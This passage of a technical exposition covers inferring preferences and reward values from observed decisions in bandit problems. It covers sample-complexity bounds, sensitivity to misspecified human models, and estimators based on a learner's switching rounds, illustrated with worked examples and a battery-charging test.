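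In bandit terms, the doctor chooses for each patient between two arms whose mean rewards differ by q − c. The observer doesn't know c but knows q, which varies from patient to patient and so acts as a discount of known size. If the doctor treats a patient with a risk of 12% and sends home one with a risk of 9%, then c lies between 0.09 and 0.12.

Laidlaw and Russell assume that a correct decision is always better than an incorrect one, which rules out an anti-rational doctor who tries to make as many mistakes as possible. A single number is then enough to describe the doctor's preferences, because the best decision depends only on how the extra losses from the two errors compare.

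### How many decisions it takes

Only patients whose risk is close to c help the observer locate c. Laidlaw and Russell use a density, p_c, to describe how common these patients are. To estimate c to within ε, they require that a patient's risk falls within ε above c with probability at least p_c·ε, and within ε below c with at least the same probability. If risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p_c is 1 and a tenth of patients are within 0.05 of a threshold in the middle of the range. If p_c is 0.1, as few as one patient in a hundred may be that close.

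For the observer's estimate to be within ε of c with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to see

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c·ε)

decisions. To prove this, note that one patient within ε above c and another within ε below it are enough to confine the estimate to the right range. The chance that n patients include nobody from one of these two groups is at most (1 − p_c·ε)ⁿ, which is less than exp(−n·p_c·ε). With n as above, this is at most δ/2 for each group, and so at most δ for both together.

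The lower bound has almost the same form. If

n < ln(1/(2δ)) / (8·p_c·ε),

then for any method there is a decision problem in which it misses c by at least ε with probability greater than δ. The proof compares two doctors, with thresholds of 0.5 − ε and 0.5 + ε. Most of their patients are certain to be having a heart attack or certain not to be, and the rest have risks near 0.5. If the observer happens to see only the certain cases, both doctors make the same decisions, so any estimate is off by at least ε for one of them.

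For a precision ε of 0.05 and a failure probability δ of 0.05, the lower bound with p_c equal to 1 is

ln(10) / (8 × 1 × 0.05) = 2.303 / 0.4 = 5.76.

Five decisions are therefore too few. With p_c equal to 0.1, the bound is 57.6, so 57 decisions are too few.

A direct calculation with the same two doctors gives a stronger bound. They disagree only about patients with risks between 0.45 and 0.55, who make up 10% of all patients when p_c is 1. The chance of seeing no such patient in 21 decisions is 0.9²¹, or 0.109. In that case, any method is wrong about one of the doctors at least half the time, so its overall failure probability is at least 0.055. It therefore takes at least 22 decisions to bring the failure probability down to 0.05.

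| Density p_c | Decisions needed, by the published lower bound | Decisions needed, by direct calculation | Decisions that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 22 | 74 |
| 0.1 | 58 | 230 | 738 |

These lower bounds describe the worst case, and some decision problems are easier. In both bounds, halving the permitted error doubles the number of decisions required. Under softmax choice, halving the standard error takes four times as many decisions, because the observer has to average out random mistakes. A doctor who follows the best rule makes no random mistakes, so each decision permanently rules out some values of c.

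If every case is clear, so that q is always 0 or 1, all doctors with a c between 0 and 1 make identical decisions. Laidlaw and Russell derive as a corollary that, for any ε below 1/4, every method has some value of c for which its estimate is off by at least ε with probability at least 1/2, regardless of the number of decisions. In their quarantine example, nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, the decision depends on how one weighs personal freedom against public health.

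### Recovering the threshold from imperfect people

Knowing that the doctor's decisions are nearly optimal is not enough to identify c. Suppose risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a doctor with a c of 0.55 treats every patient whose risk is at least 0.45. The unnecessary treatments add an average loss of only 0.005 per patient, on a scale where the losses from the two errors add up to 1. An optimal doctor with a c of 0.45 would make the same decisions, so c is not identifiable. Laidlaw and Russell prove that this can happen however small the permitted loss is. Their result resembles the one by Abdel Sadek and colleagues for learners with low regret.

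Recovery is possible when the person makes the best use of limited information. For example, a doctor in a hurry might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. An observer who knows this can calculate each patient's risk from those two measurements and then look for the threshold as before. The same number of decisions is enough, with p_c now describing the risks calculated from the two measurements. More generally, the method requires that raising c can only turn treatments into refusals.

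An observer who doesn't know which measurements the doctor uses must infer them along with c. Laidlaw and Russell prove this is also possible, under an additional smoothness condition. Roughly, if a wrong theory about the doctor's measurements can closely reproduce the decisions at the true c, it must also be able to do so at nearby values of c. The number of decisions their theorem requires grows in proportion to 1/ε² when ε is small, and increases with the variety of rules the doctor might be using. They also construct problems in which no method can avoid the 1/ε² growth.

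These results still depend on the normative assumption that the doctor weighs the available evidence correctly. Suppose a doctor consistently mistakes a 10% risk for a 20% risk and treats only patients at or above that level. The doctor's c is 0.2, but an observer who trusts the doctor's judgement would infer 0.1. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that people may not minimise expected cost at all, and that observers rarely know the true distribution of cases.

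### When the assumed rule is slightly wrong

Most observers must use a decision rule that is only approximately right, and the resulting error depends on what they are estimating. Suppose a person choosing between two arms follows softmax but presses a random button 1% of the time, and the observer assumes pure softmax. If the true gap between the arms' values is 1 temperature, the observer's estimate approaches 0.99 as the number of choices grows. If the gap is 7 temperatures, the estimate approaches 5.1, even though the KL divergence between the person's choice distribution and pure softmax with the same gap is only about 0.006 per choice. However large the gap, the estimate approaches a value below 5.3, because the random presses alone produce the worse arm once in 200 choices on average.

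The observer still identifies the better arm in this example. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows more generally that observers who assume softmax can make many kinds of error in the model and still infer a reward function with the right optimal behaviour. But if they assume perfect optimality, any error in the model can lead them to one with the wrong optimal behaviour.

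Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, first show that a small error in the model of a person's choices can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They measure the model error by KL divergence and the reward error by the squared distance between the true and estimated parameters. For any assumed model, any set of recorded actions and any limit on the divergence, they construct a person who stays within that limit but for whom the reward error is more than half its largest possible value.

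The construction requires continuous actions, such as steering angles, so it does not apply to a choice between two arms. It changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the record, making each the most likely action while very similar actions remain unlikely. The divergence stays small because the changes affect such a small part of the range. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unrealistic.

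Their second theorem is more encouraging. It assumes that the log-probability of every action, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount κ. The average squared error in the reward parameters is then at most

(2/κ) × the average KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model.

Under this assumption, improving the model always tightens the bound on the reward error, but the guarantee is weak for strong preferences. In two-armed softmax, the curvature is the Fisher information, which falls from 0.197 when the arms' rewards differ by 1 temperature to 0.0009 when they differ by 7. If the observer must allow for gaps of up to 7 temperatures instead of 1, the same divergence permits an error about 15 times as large. A person who sometimes presses a random button violates the assumption, because the log-probability of the worse arm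 levels off as the preference grows.

Hong and colleagues also ran experiments in simple grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. They found that small errors in the model did not lead to large reward errors when their conditions were likely to hold, both for several simulated biases and for a bias derived from human demonstrations.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude instead that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. They object to measuring reward errors by squared distance, because gaps of 0.01 and −0.01 are close together but favour different arms, while gaps of 1 and 100 are far apart but favour the same arm. Their own measure depends on whether two reward functions rank all possible courses of action in the same order. They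 also argue that the curvature assumption is hard to interpret, and that Hong and colleagues wrongly assume a unique best-fitting reward function, which does not exist in most real cases. For a two-armed bandit, Skalse and Abate's measure is the more forgiving one, because it only requires the observer to identify the better arm.

Much of the sensitivity to wrong assumptions in this wider field comes from planning ahead. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the standard models are not robust to errors in the discount rate (how much the person cares about later rewards) or in the account of how actions change the situation. Neither error matters when the person already knows the arms, because their choices then have no later consequences. The discount rate matters again if the person is still learning, because the benefits of exploring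 come later.

In *Human irrationality* (2021), a short-sighted person in a grid world heads for a poor reward because a better one is too many steps away for them to consider. An observer who assumes softmax with full foresight concludes that the poor reward can't be much worse than the better one. In the paper's simulations, wrongly assuming softmax harmed inference far more than any difference between the kinds of irrationality did. A known bias may therefore hinder inference less than a small one the observer has overlooked.

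### Mistaking a learner for an expert

An obvious mistake about the decision rule in bandits is to treat someone who is still learning as if they already knew the arms. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated this mistake in a five-by-five grid world with 25 possible reward functions. Some of the simulated people already knew the environment and followed a softmax rule. Others started from estimates of zero and updated them after each attempt. The observer saw 181 attempts and calculated the probability of each reward function.

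A guess without any data would give the true reward function a probability of 4%. When the observer mistook a learner for an expert, or the reverse, the final probability was barely higher. Early attempts misled the observer the most, since a learner behaves more like an expert over time. Giles and Chan see this as a reason to let people practise before data collection starts.

Getting the details of the learning process wrong did much less harm. Giles and Chan varied a parameter, ranging from 0 to 1, that controls how learners credit later rewards to earlier actions. For learners with a value of 0.5, the observer gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20% whenever it assumed a value between 0 and 0.8. The results were as poor as those from ignoring learning altogether only when the assumed value was very far off. Chan and colleagues ran similar tests in the assistive bandit,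 where an assistant also acts on what it infers.

Learners can even reveal more than experts. Giles and Chan describe a choice between two buttons that each deliver either an apple or a banana. The observer sees the fruit but not how much the person enjoys it. If both buttons deliver each fruit half the time, an expert has no reason to prefer either button, so the choices contain no information about the expert's taste in fruit. A learner doesn't know this yet. After getting an apple, a learner who prefers apples tends to press the same button again, and one who prefers bananas tends to try the other.

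## The lower bound set by how much the person explores

A learner who never tries an arm doesn't know its reward, so their choices can't reveal it to an observer. Guo and colleagues make this more precise by proving a lower bound on the observer's error that depends on how often the learner tries the arm. The bound applies to every learner and every method of inference, even if the observer knows the learner's exploration rule exactly.

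### What the theorem states

Suppose each arm pays 1 with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise, one arm is strictly the best, and every mean reward lies between 1/4 and 3/4. Pick any arm i other than the best, and let E[nᵢ] be the expected number of times the learner tries it in T choices. Then there is a second bandit, which differs from the first only in arm i's mean μᵢ, such that any estimate μ̂ᵢ computed from the choices satisfies

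E|μ̂ᵢ − μᵢ| ≥ (1/16) · min(1, 1/√E[nᵢ])

in at least one of the two bandits. The expected count E[nᵢ] is the one for the first bandit. The observer may also know the best arm's mean, for the reasons given earlier about the level of the rewards.

The theorem needs two bandits because an observer can be right about any single bandit by luck. An observer who always answers 0.4, regardless of the data, has no error if the mean happens to be 0.4. The second bandit depends only on the first bandit and the learner, so every method the observer might try fails on at least one bandit in the same pair.

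### The two-point method

The proof uses a statistical argument called Le Cam's two-point method. Suppose an observer must estimate a number that is either 0.4 or 0.5, and the data look exactly the same in both cases. The distances from any answer to 0.4 and to 0.5 add up to at least 0.1, so the error is at least 0.05 in one of the two cases. Han (2021), in *Le Cam's two-point method*, uses the term "separation condition" for the requirement that no single answer suits both cases.

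Usually the data differ somewhat between the two cases. Let ε be the distance between the two numbers, and let P(x) and Q(x) be the probabilities of seeing the record x in each case. The overlap between P and Q is the sum, over all records, of the smaller of P(x) and Q(x). It equals 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event.

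After any record x, the observer's errors in the two cases add up to at least ε. The two expected errors weight these by P(x) and Q(x), and replacing both weights by the smaller one can only reduce the total. The expected errors therefore add up to at least ε times the overlap, and the larger of them is at least half of that:

larger expected error ≥ (ε/2) · (1 − TV).

Moving the two numbers further apart increases ε and the error from confusing them, but it also reduces the overlap, which makes them easier to tell apart. The best bound therefore comes from an intermediate distance.

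Total variation is hard to calculate for a long record. Pinsker's inequality, one of several such relations that Scarlett lists in *Lower Bounds for Estimation and Learning*, limits it by the KL divergence:

TV ≤ √(KL/2).

### The proof

Guo and colleagues first consider an observer who sees every reward as well as every choice. By the data processing inequality, any lower bound on this observer's error also holds for the actual observer, who sees only the choices.

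They then construct the second bandit by moving arm i's mean a distance ε towards the middle of the range. In the running example, A's mean stays at 0.6 and B's mean rises from 0.4 to 0.4 + ε.

The next step is to calculate the KL divergence between the full histories of choices and rewards in the two bandits. The probability of a history is a product of the learner's choice probabilities and the reward probabilities. The learner follows the same rule in both bandits, so after the same past they choose each arm with the same probability, and these terms cancel when we divide one history's probability by the other. The rewards from A cancel too, because A is the same in both. Only the rewards from B are left, and each adds the divergence of a single payoff on average. This gives

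KL(histories) = E[n_B] · KL(one payoff from B).

*On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) proves a general inequality of this kind, which Guo and colleagues use. For each arm that differs, it multiplies the expected number of tries by the divergence per try, then adds up the results. It also covers learners who decide when to stop.

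For a small shift, the divergence of one payoff grows with the square of the shift. Lattimore and Szepesvári show that this is true of most families of reward distributions. With means between 1/4 and 3/4 it is at most (16/3)ε². Pinsker's inequality then gives TV ≤ ε · √(8E[n_B]/3), and the two-point argument gives

larger expected error ≥ (ε/2) · (1 − ε · √(8E[n_B]/3)).

The right-hand side reaches its maximum of 0.077/√E[n_B] when ε is 0.306/√E[n_B], which makes the bracket equal to 1/2. If the learner tries B fewer than 1.5 times on average, the proof replaces E[n_B] with 1.5 so that the shift never exceeds 1/4, and the bound becomes 1/16. The theorem uses the constant 1/16, or 0.0625, for both cases.

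The shift depends on E[n_B], so the second bandit depends on the learner. Lattimore and Szepesvári describe this as one of two ways bandit lower bounds go beyond Le Cam's original method. The other is that the data arrive in sequence.

The argument needs care when exploration is very rare, because a shift larger than B's gap makes B the best arm in the second bandit. An observer who knows the best arm's mean could then use it to tell the two bandits apart. With a gap of 0.2, the shift is this large only if the learner tries B fewer than about 2.3 times on average.

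### Why the conditions on rewards matter

The range from 1/4 to 3/4 keeps the rewards noisy. An arm that gives a reward of 1 only once in a thousand tries has a standard deviation of 0.032. Averaging n of its rewards gives a standard error of 0.032/√n, about half the theorem's minimum of 1/(16√n). The theorem would therefore be false for such an arm, though it would hold with a smaller constant than 1/16.

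The bound fails for some reward distributions. Lattimore and Szepesvári give an exercise in which every payoff is exactly 1 above or 1 below the arm's mean. Anyone who has seen both payoffs knows the mean, so further tries give no more information about it. Even a tiny shift in the mean makes the divergence infinite, so the two-point argument gives no bound.

### A million choices

Suppose the person in the running example follows a UCB rule and adds the bonus √(2 log T/n) to the average of an arm they have tried n times. With a million choices, 2 log T is 27.6. By the end, A's bonus has shrunk to about 0.005, because the person has chosen A almost every time. The person stops trying B once its bonus no longer makes up for the gap of 0.2, which happens when the bonus falls to about 0.2053. If we treat the averages as equal to the true means, this takes

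27.63 / 0.2053² ≈ 655 tries.

The earlier formula, log T/Δ², gave 345. Most of the difference comes from the factor of 2 in this rule's bonus.

With 655 tries, the theorem's minimum error for B's mean is 0.0625/√655, or 0.0024. The proof shifts B's mean by 0.012, so B pays with probability 0.4 in one bandit and 0.412 in the other. The divergence between their full histories is only 0.19, so the typical odds after a million choices are 1.2 to 1.

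The minimum is conservative. An observer who averaged all 655 payoffs from B would have an expected error of about 0.015, six times the minimum. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how the error must change with exploration than for predicting the error's size.

Halving the minimum requires four times as many tries of B. Under this rule, the number of tries grows in proportion to log T, so log T must quadruple and the horizon must rise from 10⁶ to 10²⁴. At one choice per second, 10⁶ choices take about twelve days and 10²⁴ take about 3 × 10¹⁶ years.

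Petriconi and colleagues make the same point in general terms. For standard low-regret learners, the minimum error falls only as 1/√(log T), and a faster decline requires a learner who deliberately explores more than they need to. (Their own method avoids this limit by estimating the learner's beliefs instead of the true means.)

Guo and colleagues describe such learners by replacing log T in the bonus with (T^α − 1)/α, where the exploration exponent α is between 0 and 1. This expression approaches log T as α approaches 0. With α = 0.25, the same calculation gives about 5,270 tries of B in a million choices and a minimum error of 0.00086. Halving this minimum takes roughly 250 times as many choices, compared with 10¹⁸ times as many for the standard rule.

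### The price in regret

With two arms, the person's regret R is Δ · E[n_B]. Substituting R/Δ for E[n_B] in the theorem gives

E|μ̂_B − μ_B| ≥ (1/16) · min(1, √(Δ/R)).

For the standard UCB learner, the regret R is 0.2 × 655 = 131 and the minimum error is again 0.0024. With an α of 0.25, the regret is about 1,050. The person loses eight times as much reward, and the observer's minimum error falls by a factor of about 2.8.

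For a fixed gap, the person's regret and the observer's minimum error can't both be small. With three or more arms, the relationship is less direct because regret adds up the losses from all of them. A regret of 131 might come entirely from arm C while the person barely tries B. The observer's error for each arm depends on how many times the person chose that arm.

Under the UCB rule, the expected count is itself roughly 2 log T/Δ², so the minimum error is roughly

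Δ / (16 · √(2 log T)).

This is a fixed percentage of the gap, about 1.2% for a million choices. A larger gap is therefore harder to measure in absolute terms, because the person gives up on the worse arm sooner, but no harder in relative terms.

There is also a limit to how little a good learner can explore. A classic result by Lai and Robbins, which Kaufmann and colleagues derive in a few lines from the inequality used above, applies to learners whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every bandit of the given type. Such a learner must eventually try B at least

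log T / KL(B‖A)

times, where KL(B‖A) is the divergence between one payoff from B and one from A. The reason is that B might really be slightly better than A. A learner who tried B much less often would too often fail to notice, and would then lose reward on almost every choice.

In the example the divergence is 0.081, so for a million choices the formula gives 170 tries. Some rules, including Thompson sampling and KL-UCB (a refined version of UCB), approach this limit in the long run. With 170 tries, the person's regret is only 34, but the observer's minimum error doubles to 0.0048. An observer who wants to know what the worse options are worth is therefore better off watching a less efficient learner, provided the learner's choices respond to the rewards.

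### The bound does not measure the cost of hidden rewards

The proof assumes that the observer sees the rewards, and Guo and colleagues remark that the same lower bound applies to an observer who sees both the choices and the rewards. The bound therefore reflects how little the learner has sampled the arm, and it doesn't measure how much worse the observer does when the rewards are hidden. For some learners, hiding the rewards makes little difference, because Guo and colleagues have estimators that nearly reach the bound using only the choices of a learner that follows a known UCB rule.

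Other learners incur much more regret. In explore-then-commit, the person tries all the arms for a fixed number of rounds, then picks the arm with the highest average and stays with it. Guo and colleagues use a version in which the trial phase lasts about T^(2/3) rounds. This is still a low-regret learner, since T^(2/3) grows more slowly than T. Regret of this order is also close to the best that such a schedule can guarantee when the gaps are unknown. Lattimore and Szepesvári include an exercise to prove that, whatever the length of the trial phase, some bandit makes the regret at least proportional to T^(2/3) once T is large.

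With a million choices, the trial phase lasts 10,000 rounds and includes 5,000 tries of each arm. The theorem gives a minimum error of 0.0625/√5000, or 0.0009, for B's mean. This looks better than the minimum for the UCB learner.

But the person would have made these 5,000 tries whatever rewards B gave, so the tries contain no information about those rewards. Only the choice of which arm to commit to depends on the rewards, so the limit of log₂ K bits for someone who always picks the best arm applies here too. With two arms, the whole record can reveal at most 1 bit about the rewards, however long the trial phase is.

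The two-point method also applies directly to the choices. Suppose A's mean is 0.6 in two bandits, while B's mean is 0.25 in one and 0.55 in the other. After 5,000 tries of each arm, the difference between the arms' averages has a standard error of about 0.01. The smaller gap between the means, 0.05, is five times that, so in both bandits the person commits to A, with less than one chance in a million of committing to B. The two bandits therefore produce almost identical distributions of choices. Since B's means are 0.3 apart, every method that uses only the choices has an expected error of at least 0.15, to within rounding, in one of the two bandits. This is 170 times the theorem's minimum. An observer who saw the rewards could estimate B's mean by averaging its 5,000 payoffs, with a standard error of 0.007.

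Guo and colleagues conclude that an observer can estimate the rewards only if the person's behaviour changes with them. An accurate estimate requires the person to try the options often, but this helps an observer who cannot see the rewards only if the rewards influence when the person tries each option.

### Why counting the tries is not enough

The UCB learner does change behaviour with the gap, and many other good learners do too. In each case the number of tries of an inferior arm is roughly a constant times log T/Δ². This suggests an estimator that does not depend on the details of the rule. The observer counts the tries, n, and calculates

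Δ̂ = C₀ · √(log T/n),

using the same constant C₀ for every arm. Guo and colleagues call this the naive estimator and show that its error doesn't shrink to zero as the horizon grows.

To recover the gap, the observer has to choose the right constant C₀. If the person tries B about c · log T/Δ² times, substituting this for n gives an estimate of Δ · C₀/√c. The horizon cancels, so as the record gets longer, the estimate approaches C₀/√c times the gap. This equals the gap only if C₀ is √c, and the observer needs to know the learner's rule to calculate c. For the UCB learner above, c approaches 2, so an observer who chooses a C₀ of 1 gets an estimate of 0.145 after a million choices and 0.141 in the limit, while the true gap is 0.2.

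The following table shows what happens if the observer always uses √2, the right constant for standard UCB. In every row, the true gap is 0.2 and the horizon is a million choices.

| How the person learns | Tries of B | Regret | Minimum error from the theorem | Gap inferred from the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As efficiently as the Lai–Robbins limit allows | 170 | 34 | 0.0048 | 0.40 |
| Standard UCB | 655 | 131 | 0.0024 | 0.21 |
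| UCB with an α of 0.25 | 5,270 | 1,050 | 0.0009 | 0.07 |
| Explore-then-commit | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.0009 | 0.07 |

The estimate is twice the true gap for the most efficient learner and about a third of it for the last two, yet the theorem's minimum error is always below 0.005. The observer cannot tell from the count alone that the constant is wrong, since a standard UCB learner with a gap of about 0.4 would also produce a count of 170.

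For an efficient learner, the constant also depends on the reward distributions. The Lai–Robbins formula uses the divergence between the two arms' payoffs, which can differ between pairs of arms with the same gap. Means of 0.95 and 0.75 differ by 0.2, just like 0.6 and 0.4, but the divergence is 0.225 instead of 0.081, so the learner needs 61 tries instead of 170. If the rewards follow a normal distribution with variance s, the formula gives 2s log T/Δ² tries, so halving the variance reduces the count as much as making the gap 1.4 times as large.

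Comparing arms within one person's record removes only some of this uncertainty. Suppose three arms have means of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, so the third arm's gap from the first is twice the second arm's. At the Lai–Robbins limit, a learner tries the second arm 90 times and the third 27 times in a million choices. The naive estimator then gives a ratio between the gaps of √(90/27), or about 1.8 instead of 2, whatever value of C₀ the observer uses.

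The count also leaves out the order of the choices. When a UCB learner last switches from B back to A, the sum of average and bonus is almost equal for the two arms, so an observer who knows the bonus formula can calculate the gap between the averages at that moment. The observer can't do this with explore-then-commit, because the payoffs don't affect when the person stops trying B.

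## Recovering rewards from a known exploration rule

Guo and colleagues estimate an arm's gap from the point at which a learner who follows a known exploration rule stops trying that arm, because the rule is then close to a tie. Their estimators cover two families of rules. Rules in both families combine average payoffs with allowances for uncertainty. The observer can't see the average payoffs but can calculate the allowances from the number of tries.

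### Successive elimination

Under successive elimination, the person tries every remaining arm once, compares the averages, drops any arm that looks clearly worse, and repeats. The threshold for "clearly worse" depends on a confidence width,

C(n) = √(2 log T/n),

where n is the number of times the person has tried each remaining arm. They drop an arm when its average is at least 2C(n) below the highest average. When only one arm remains, they choose it until the end.

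Guo and colleagues call an arm's last try its switching round. Write x̄_A and x̄_B for the average payoffs of A and B. If the person drops B after n tries of each arm, then

x̄_A − x̄_B ≥ 2C(n).

They kept B one try earlier, so the difference between the averages was still below 2C(n − 1). When n is large, one more payoff from each arm barely changes the averages or the width, so the difference must now be close to 2C(n). The observer uses 2C(n) as the estimate of the gap.

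In the running example, if we again assume the averages equal the true means, the person drops B when 2C(n) falls to 0.2, after about 2,763 tries of each arm. The observer sees the person alternate between A and B for about 5,500 choices and then choose only A. The width at the last try of B is 0.1, so the observer estimates a gap of 0.2.

An explore-then-commit learner could produce exactly the same record, and the estimate would then be meaningless.

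### The last switch under UCB

A UCB learner, whose bonus for each arm is the same width C(n), never permanently stops choosing an arm and may return to B after thousands of choices of A. Guo and colleagues therefore define B's switching round as the last choice of B that has a choice of A somewhere after it. This excludes a final run of B's that the horizon cuts short.

When the person chose B for that last time, B's total was at least as high as A's:

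x̄_B + C_B ≥ x̄_A + C_A.

When they next chose A, the order had reversed. With x̄_B′ and C_B′ for B's updated average and width,

x̄_A + C_A ≥ x̄_B′ + C_B′.

A's average and width are the same in both lines, because the person did not try A in between. Rearranging the two lines gives

x̄_A − x̄_B ≤ C_B − C_A and x̄_A − x̄_B′ ≥ C_B′ − C_A.

B's average and width have changed by only one try, so the two limits nearly coincide. The estimator is

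Δ̂ = C_B − C_A.

In the example, the last try of B comes when the person has tried B about 655 times and A about 950,000 times. The widths are then

C_B = √(27.63/655) = 0.205 and C_A = √(27.63/950,000) = 0.005,

and the estimated gap is 0.200. One payoff can change B's average by at most 0.0015, so the difference between the averages must be within about 0.002 of this estimate.

The learner's averages are a much larger source of error. After 655 tries, B's average has a standard error of 0.019, and this error carries over to the observer's estimate. An observer who saw all 655 payoffs and averaged them would have the same standard error, so hiding the rewards barely reduces the observer's accuracy here.

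Most of the estimate comes from C_B, which depends only on how many times the person tried B. C_B equals the naive count-based estimate with the correct constant, √2. Subtracting C_A corrects that estimate from 0.205 to 0.200. The correction is larger for people who explore more. With an exploration exponent α of 0.25, the final widths are 0.216 for C_B and 0.016 for C_A.

### How close the estimators come to the lower bound

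For both rules, Guo and colleagues prove that the expected error for any arm i other than the best is at most

M · √(log(E[nᵢ]·√K) / E[nᵢ]),

where K is the number of arms and M is a constant that doesn't depend on the bandit. The lower bound is (1/16)/√E[nᵢ] when the person tries the arm at least once on average. Both bounds shrink as 1/√E[nᵢ], apart from the logarithm in the upper one. With two arms and 655 tries, the square root of that logarithm is 2.6, and it rises to only 3.7 with a thousand times as many tries. The theorem leaves M unspecified, so it guarantees how the error shrinks and not its size in a particular record.

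The proof accounts for two sources of error. First, the difference between the widths may not exactly match the difference between the averages, but this mismatch shrinks quickly, roughly in proportion to 1/n. Second, the averages may differ from the true means at the switching round. Standard results for the average of n payoffs don't apply directly, because the payoffs themselves determine when the switching round occurs. For example, a run of unusually low payoffs from B makes the person stop early with an average that is too low. The proof therefore bounds the error of the averages at every possible number of tries at once, which introduces the logarithm.

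For UCB, the proof must also show that the person has tried A often enough by B's switching round, because an unreliable average for A would make the estimate unreliable too. Guo and colleagues say their result on this point appears to be the first of its kind.

The theorem requires a horizon T of at least 64 · log T/Δ² for two arms, or the sum of these terms over all the inferior arms if there are more, so that the most-tried arm is very likely the best one. When T is one million, the requirement for a gap Δ of 0.2 is about 22,000 choices, which is easily met, and the theorem covers gaps down to about 0.03.

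### What the observer must know

The observer needs to know which rule the person follows. If the observer applies the UCB estimator to someone who uses successive elimination, the estimated gap is zero, because the person has tried both arms equally often at B's last try and the two widths are equal. If the observer instead applies the successive elimination estimator to a UCB learner, the observer doubles the width for B and estimates a gap of 0.41, about twice the true gap.

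The observer must also know the constants in the widths, including the horizon and the exploration exponent. They can treat the arm tried most often as the best, but they need its mean to turn gaps into mean rewards.

If the constants are unknown, the observer can still recover the gaps up to one common scale. Each width can be written as b/√n, where b is unknown. Both estimators are proportional to b, so a wrong value of b multiplies every estimated gap by the same factor. For example, a UCB learner might have a third arm, C, with a gap of 0.4, and try it about 168 times. An observer who assumes half the true b gets gaps of 0.1 and 0.2 for B and C instead of 0.2 and 0.4, but still correctly concludes that C is twice as far behind A as B is. Guo and colleagues point out that such comparisons are often sufficient. An observer who knows one of the gaps from another source can calculate b and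 then all the other gaps.

The widths must still shrink as 1/√n. If the person's bonus instead shrank as 1/∛n, they would try B about eight times as often as C in this example, and the observer would conclude that C is 2.8 times as far behind as B.

Occasional slips can cause large errors too. Suppose the person follows UCB but picks B by accident in 1% of a million choices. These slips alone add about 10,000 tries of B, which shrinks its confidence width to about 0.05 and makes the estimated gap less than a quarter of the true one.

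Guo and colleagues argue that assuming a known rule is reasonable for automated experiments, where UCB is a standard choice. They acknowledge that people are known to randomise, but leave learners who do so to future work.

### Simulations and a test on battery charging

In their main simulation, Guo and colleagues used two arms with mean rewards of 1 and 0.5 and normally distributed payoffs with a variance of 1. The simulated learner followed UCB with an α of 0.15 or 0.25 and made between 500 and 5,000 choices. Over 100 runs, the mean squared error was smaller for the learner that explored more. When the researchers plotted error against regret on logarithmic scales, the results for both α values fell on the same line, with a slope close to −1. Doubling the learner's regret therefore roughly halved the mean squared error. Successive elimination gave similar results.

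These results are somewhat better than the theory guarantees. The theorem assumes payoffs between 0 and 1, and its condition requires more than 5,000 choices when α is 0.25. With four arms and means of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, the worst arm was the hardest to estimate because the learner stopped choosing it earliest.

Engineers searching for the charging protocol that makes batteries last longest run few experiments on the poor protocols, but may later want to know how poor they were. In the battery test, Guo and colleagues treated each protocol as an arm and the battery's expected lifetime as its mean reward. They fitted normal distributions to a mixture of laboratory data and physical simulations, then ran UCB with an α of 0.25 on the fitted distributions. The observer saw only which protocols the algorithm tested.

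At high temperature, lifetimes ranged from 573 to 1,208 cycles. With 20 protocols and 250 runs, the estimates improved as the record grew longer. At low temperature, lifetimes ranged from 901 to 962 cycles, so the largest gap was about a tenth as large. One protocol had a similar lifetime in both conditions. In a test with four protocols, the observer estimated that lifetime more accurately at low temperature, where the protocol's smaller gap led the algorithm to test it more often.

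This test used widths adjusted to the variance of the payoffs, which the observer also knew. Another test, on virus replication data, used 100, 200 or 400 genes as arms. The error for one gene barely depended on the number of others, as expected from the small effect of K in the upper bound.

### Arms that share features

So far, trying B has told the person nothing about A. But a viewer who enjoys one thriller will expect to enjoy others. In a linear bandit, each arm is a list of d features, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them:

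μ(a) = a₁θ₁ + … + a_dθ_d.

The observer now wants to estimate the d weights, which would also let the observer predict rewards for arms the person has never tried. The estimators above don't apply here, because every payoff changes the person's estimates of all the arms.

Guha, James and colleagues (2024), in *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits*, solve this problem for a learner who uses phased elimination. The learner works in phases, and the target accuracy ε halves from one phase to the next, so phase 6 has an ε of 1/64. In each phase, they

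1. divide their tries among the remaining arms so as to estimate all the rewards well,
2. fit the weights to that phase's payoffs by least squares, and
3. drop every arm whose estimated reward is more than 2ε below the best.

Since ε halves each phase, an arm the learner drops in one phase was at most 4ε behind in the previous phase's estimates. Suppose the learner's largest estimation error in each phase is ιε, with ι below 1. The true gap is then at most 4(1 + ι)ε, and the observer guesses half of that. If ι is 0.5, an arm dropped in phase 6 has a gap of at most 0.094, so a guess of 0.047 is off by no more than 0.047. This is coarser than in ordinary successive elimination, where the switching round is known to within a single try.

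The observer then picks d arms from the last group that the learner dropped and fits the weights to their guessed rewards. The feature vectors of these arms must point in sufficiently different directions, because if two arms have almost the same features, a small error in their rewards can produce a large error in the weights. But the last arms dropped are nearly as good as the best arm and often have similar features to it.

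How serious this conflict is depends on the shape of the set of arms. Guha and colleagues describe the shape with a number ω, and assume that the last group contains arms at an angle of roughly ε^(1/ω) from the best one. Errors in the rewards are of order ε, and dividing by the angle gives an error in the weights of order ε^(1 − 1/ω). A phase with accuracy ε takes roughly 1/ε² choices, so ε is of order 1/√T and the error is of order

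T^(−(ω − 1)/(2ω)).

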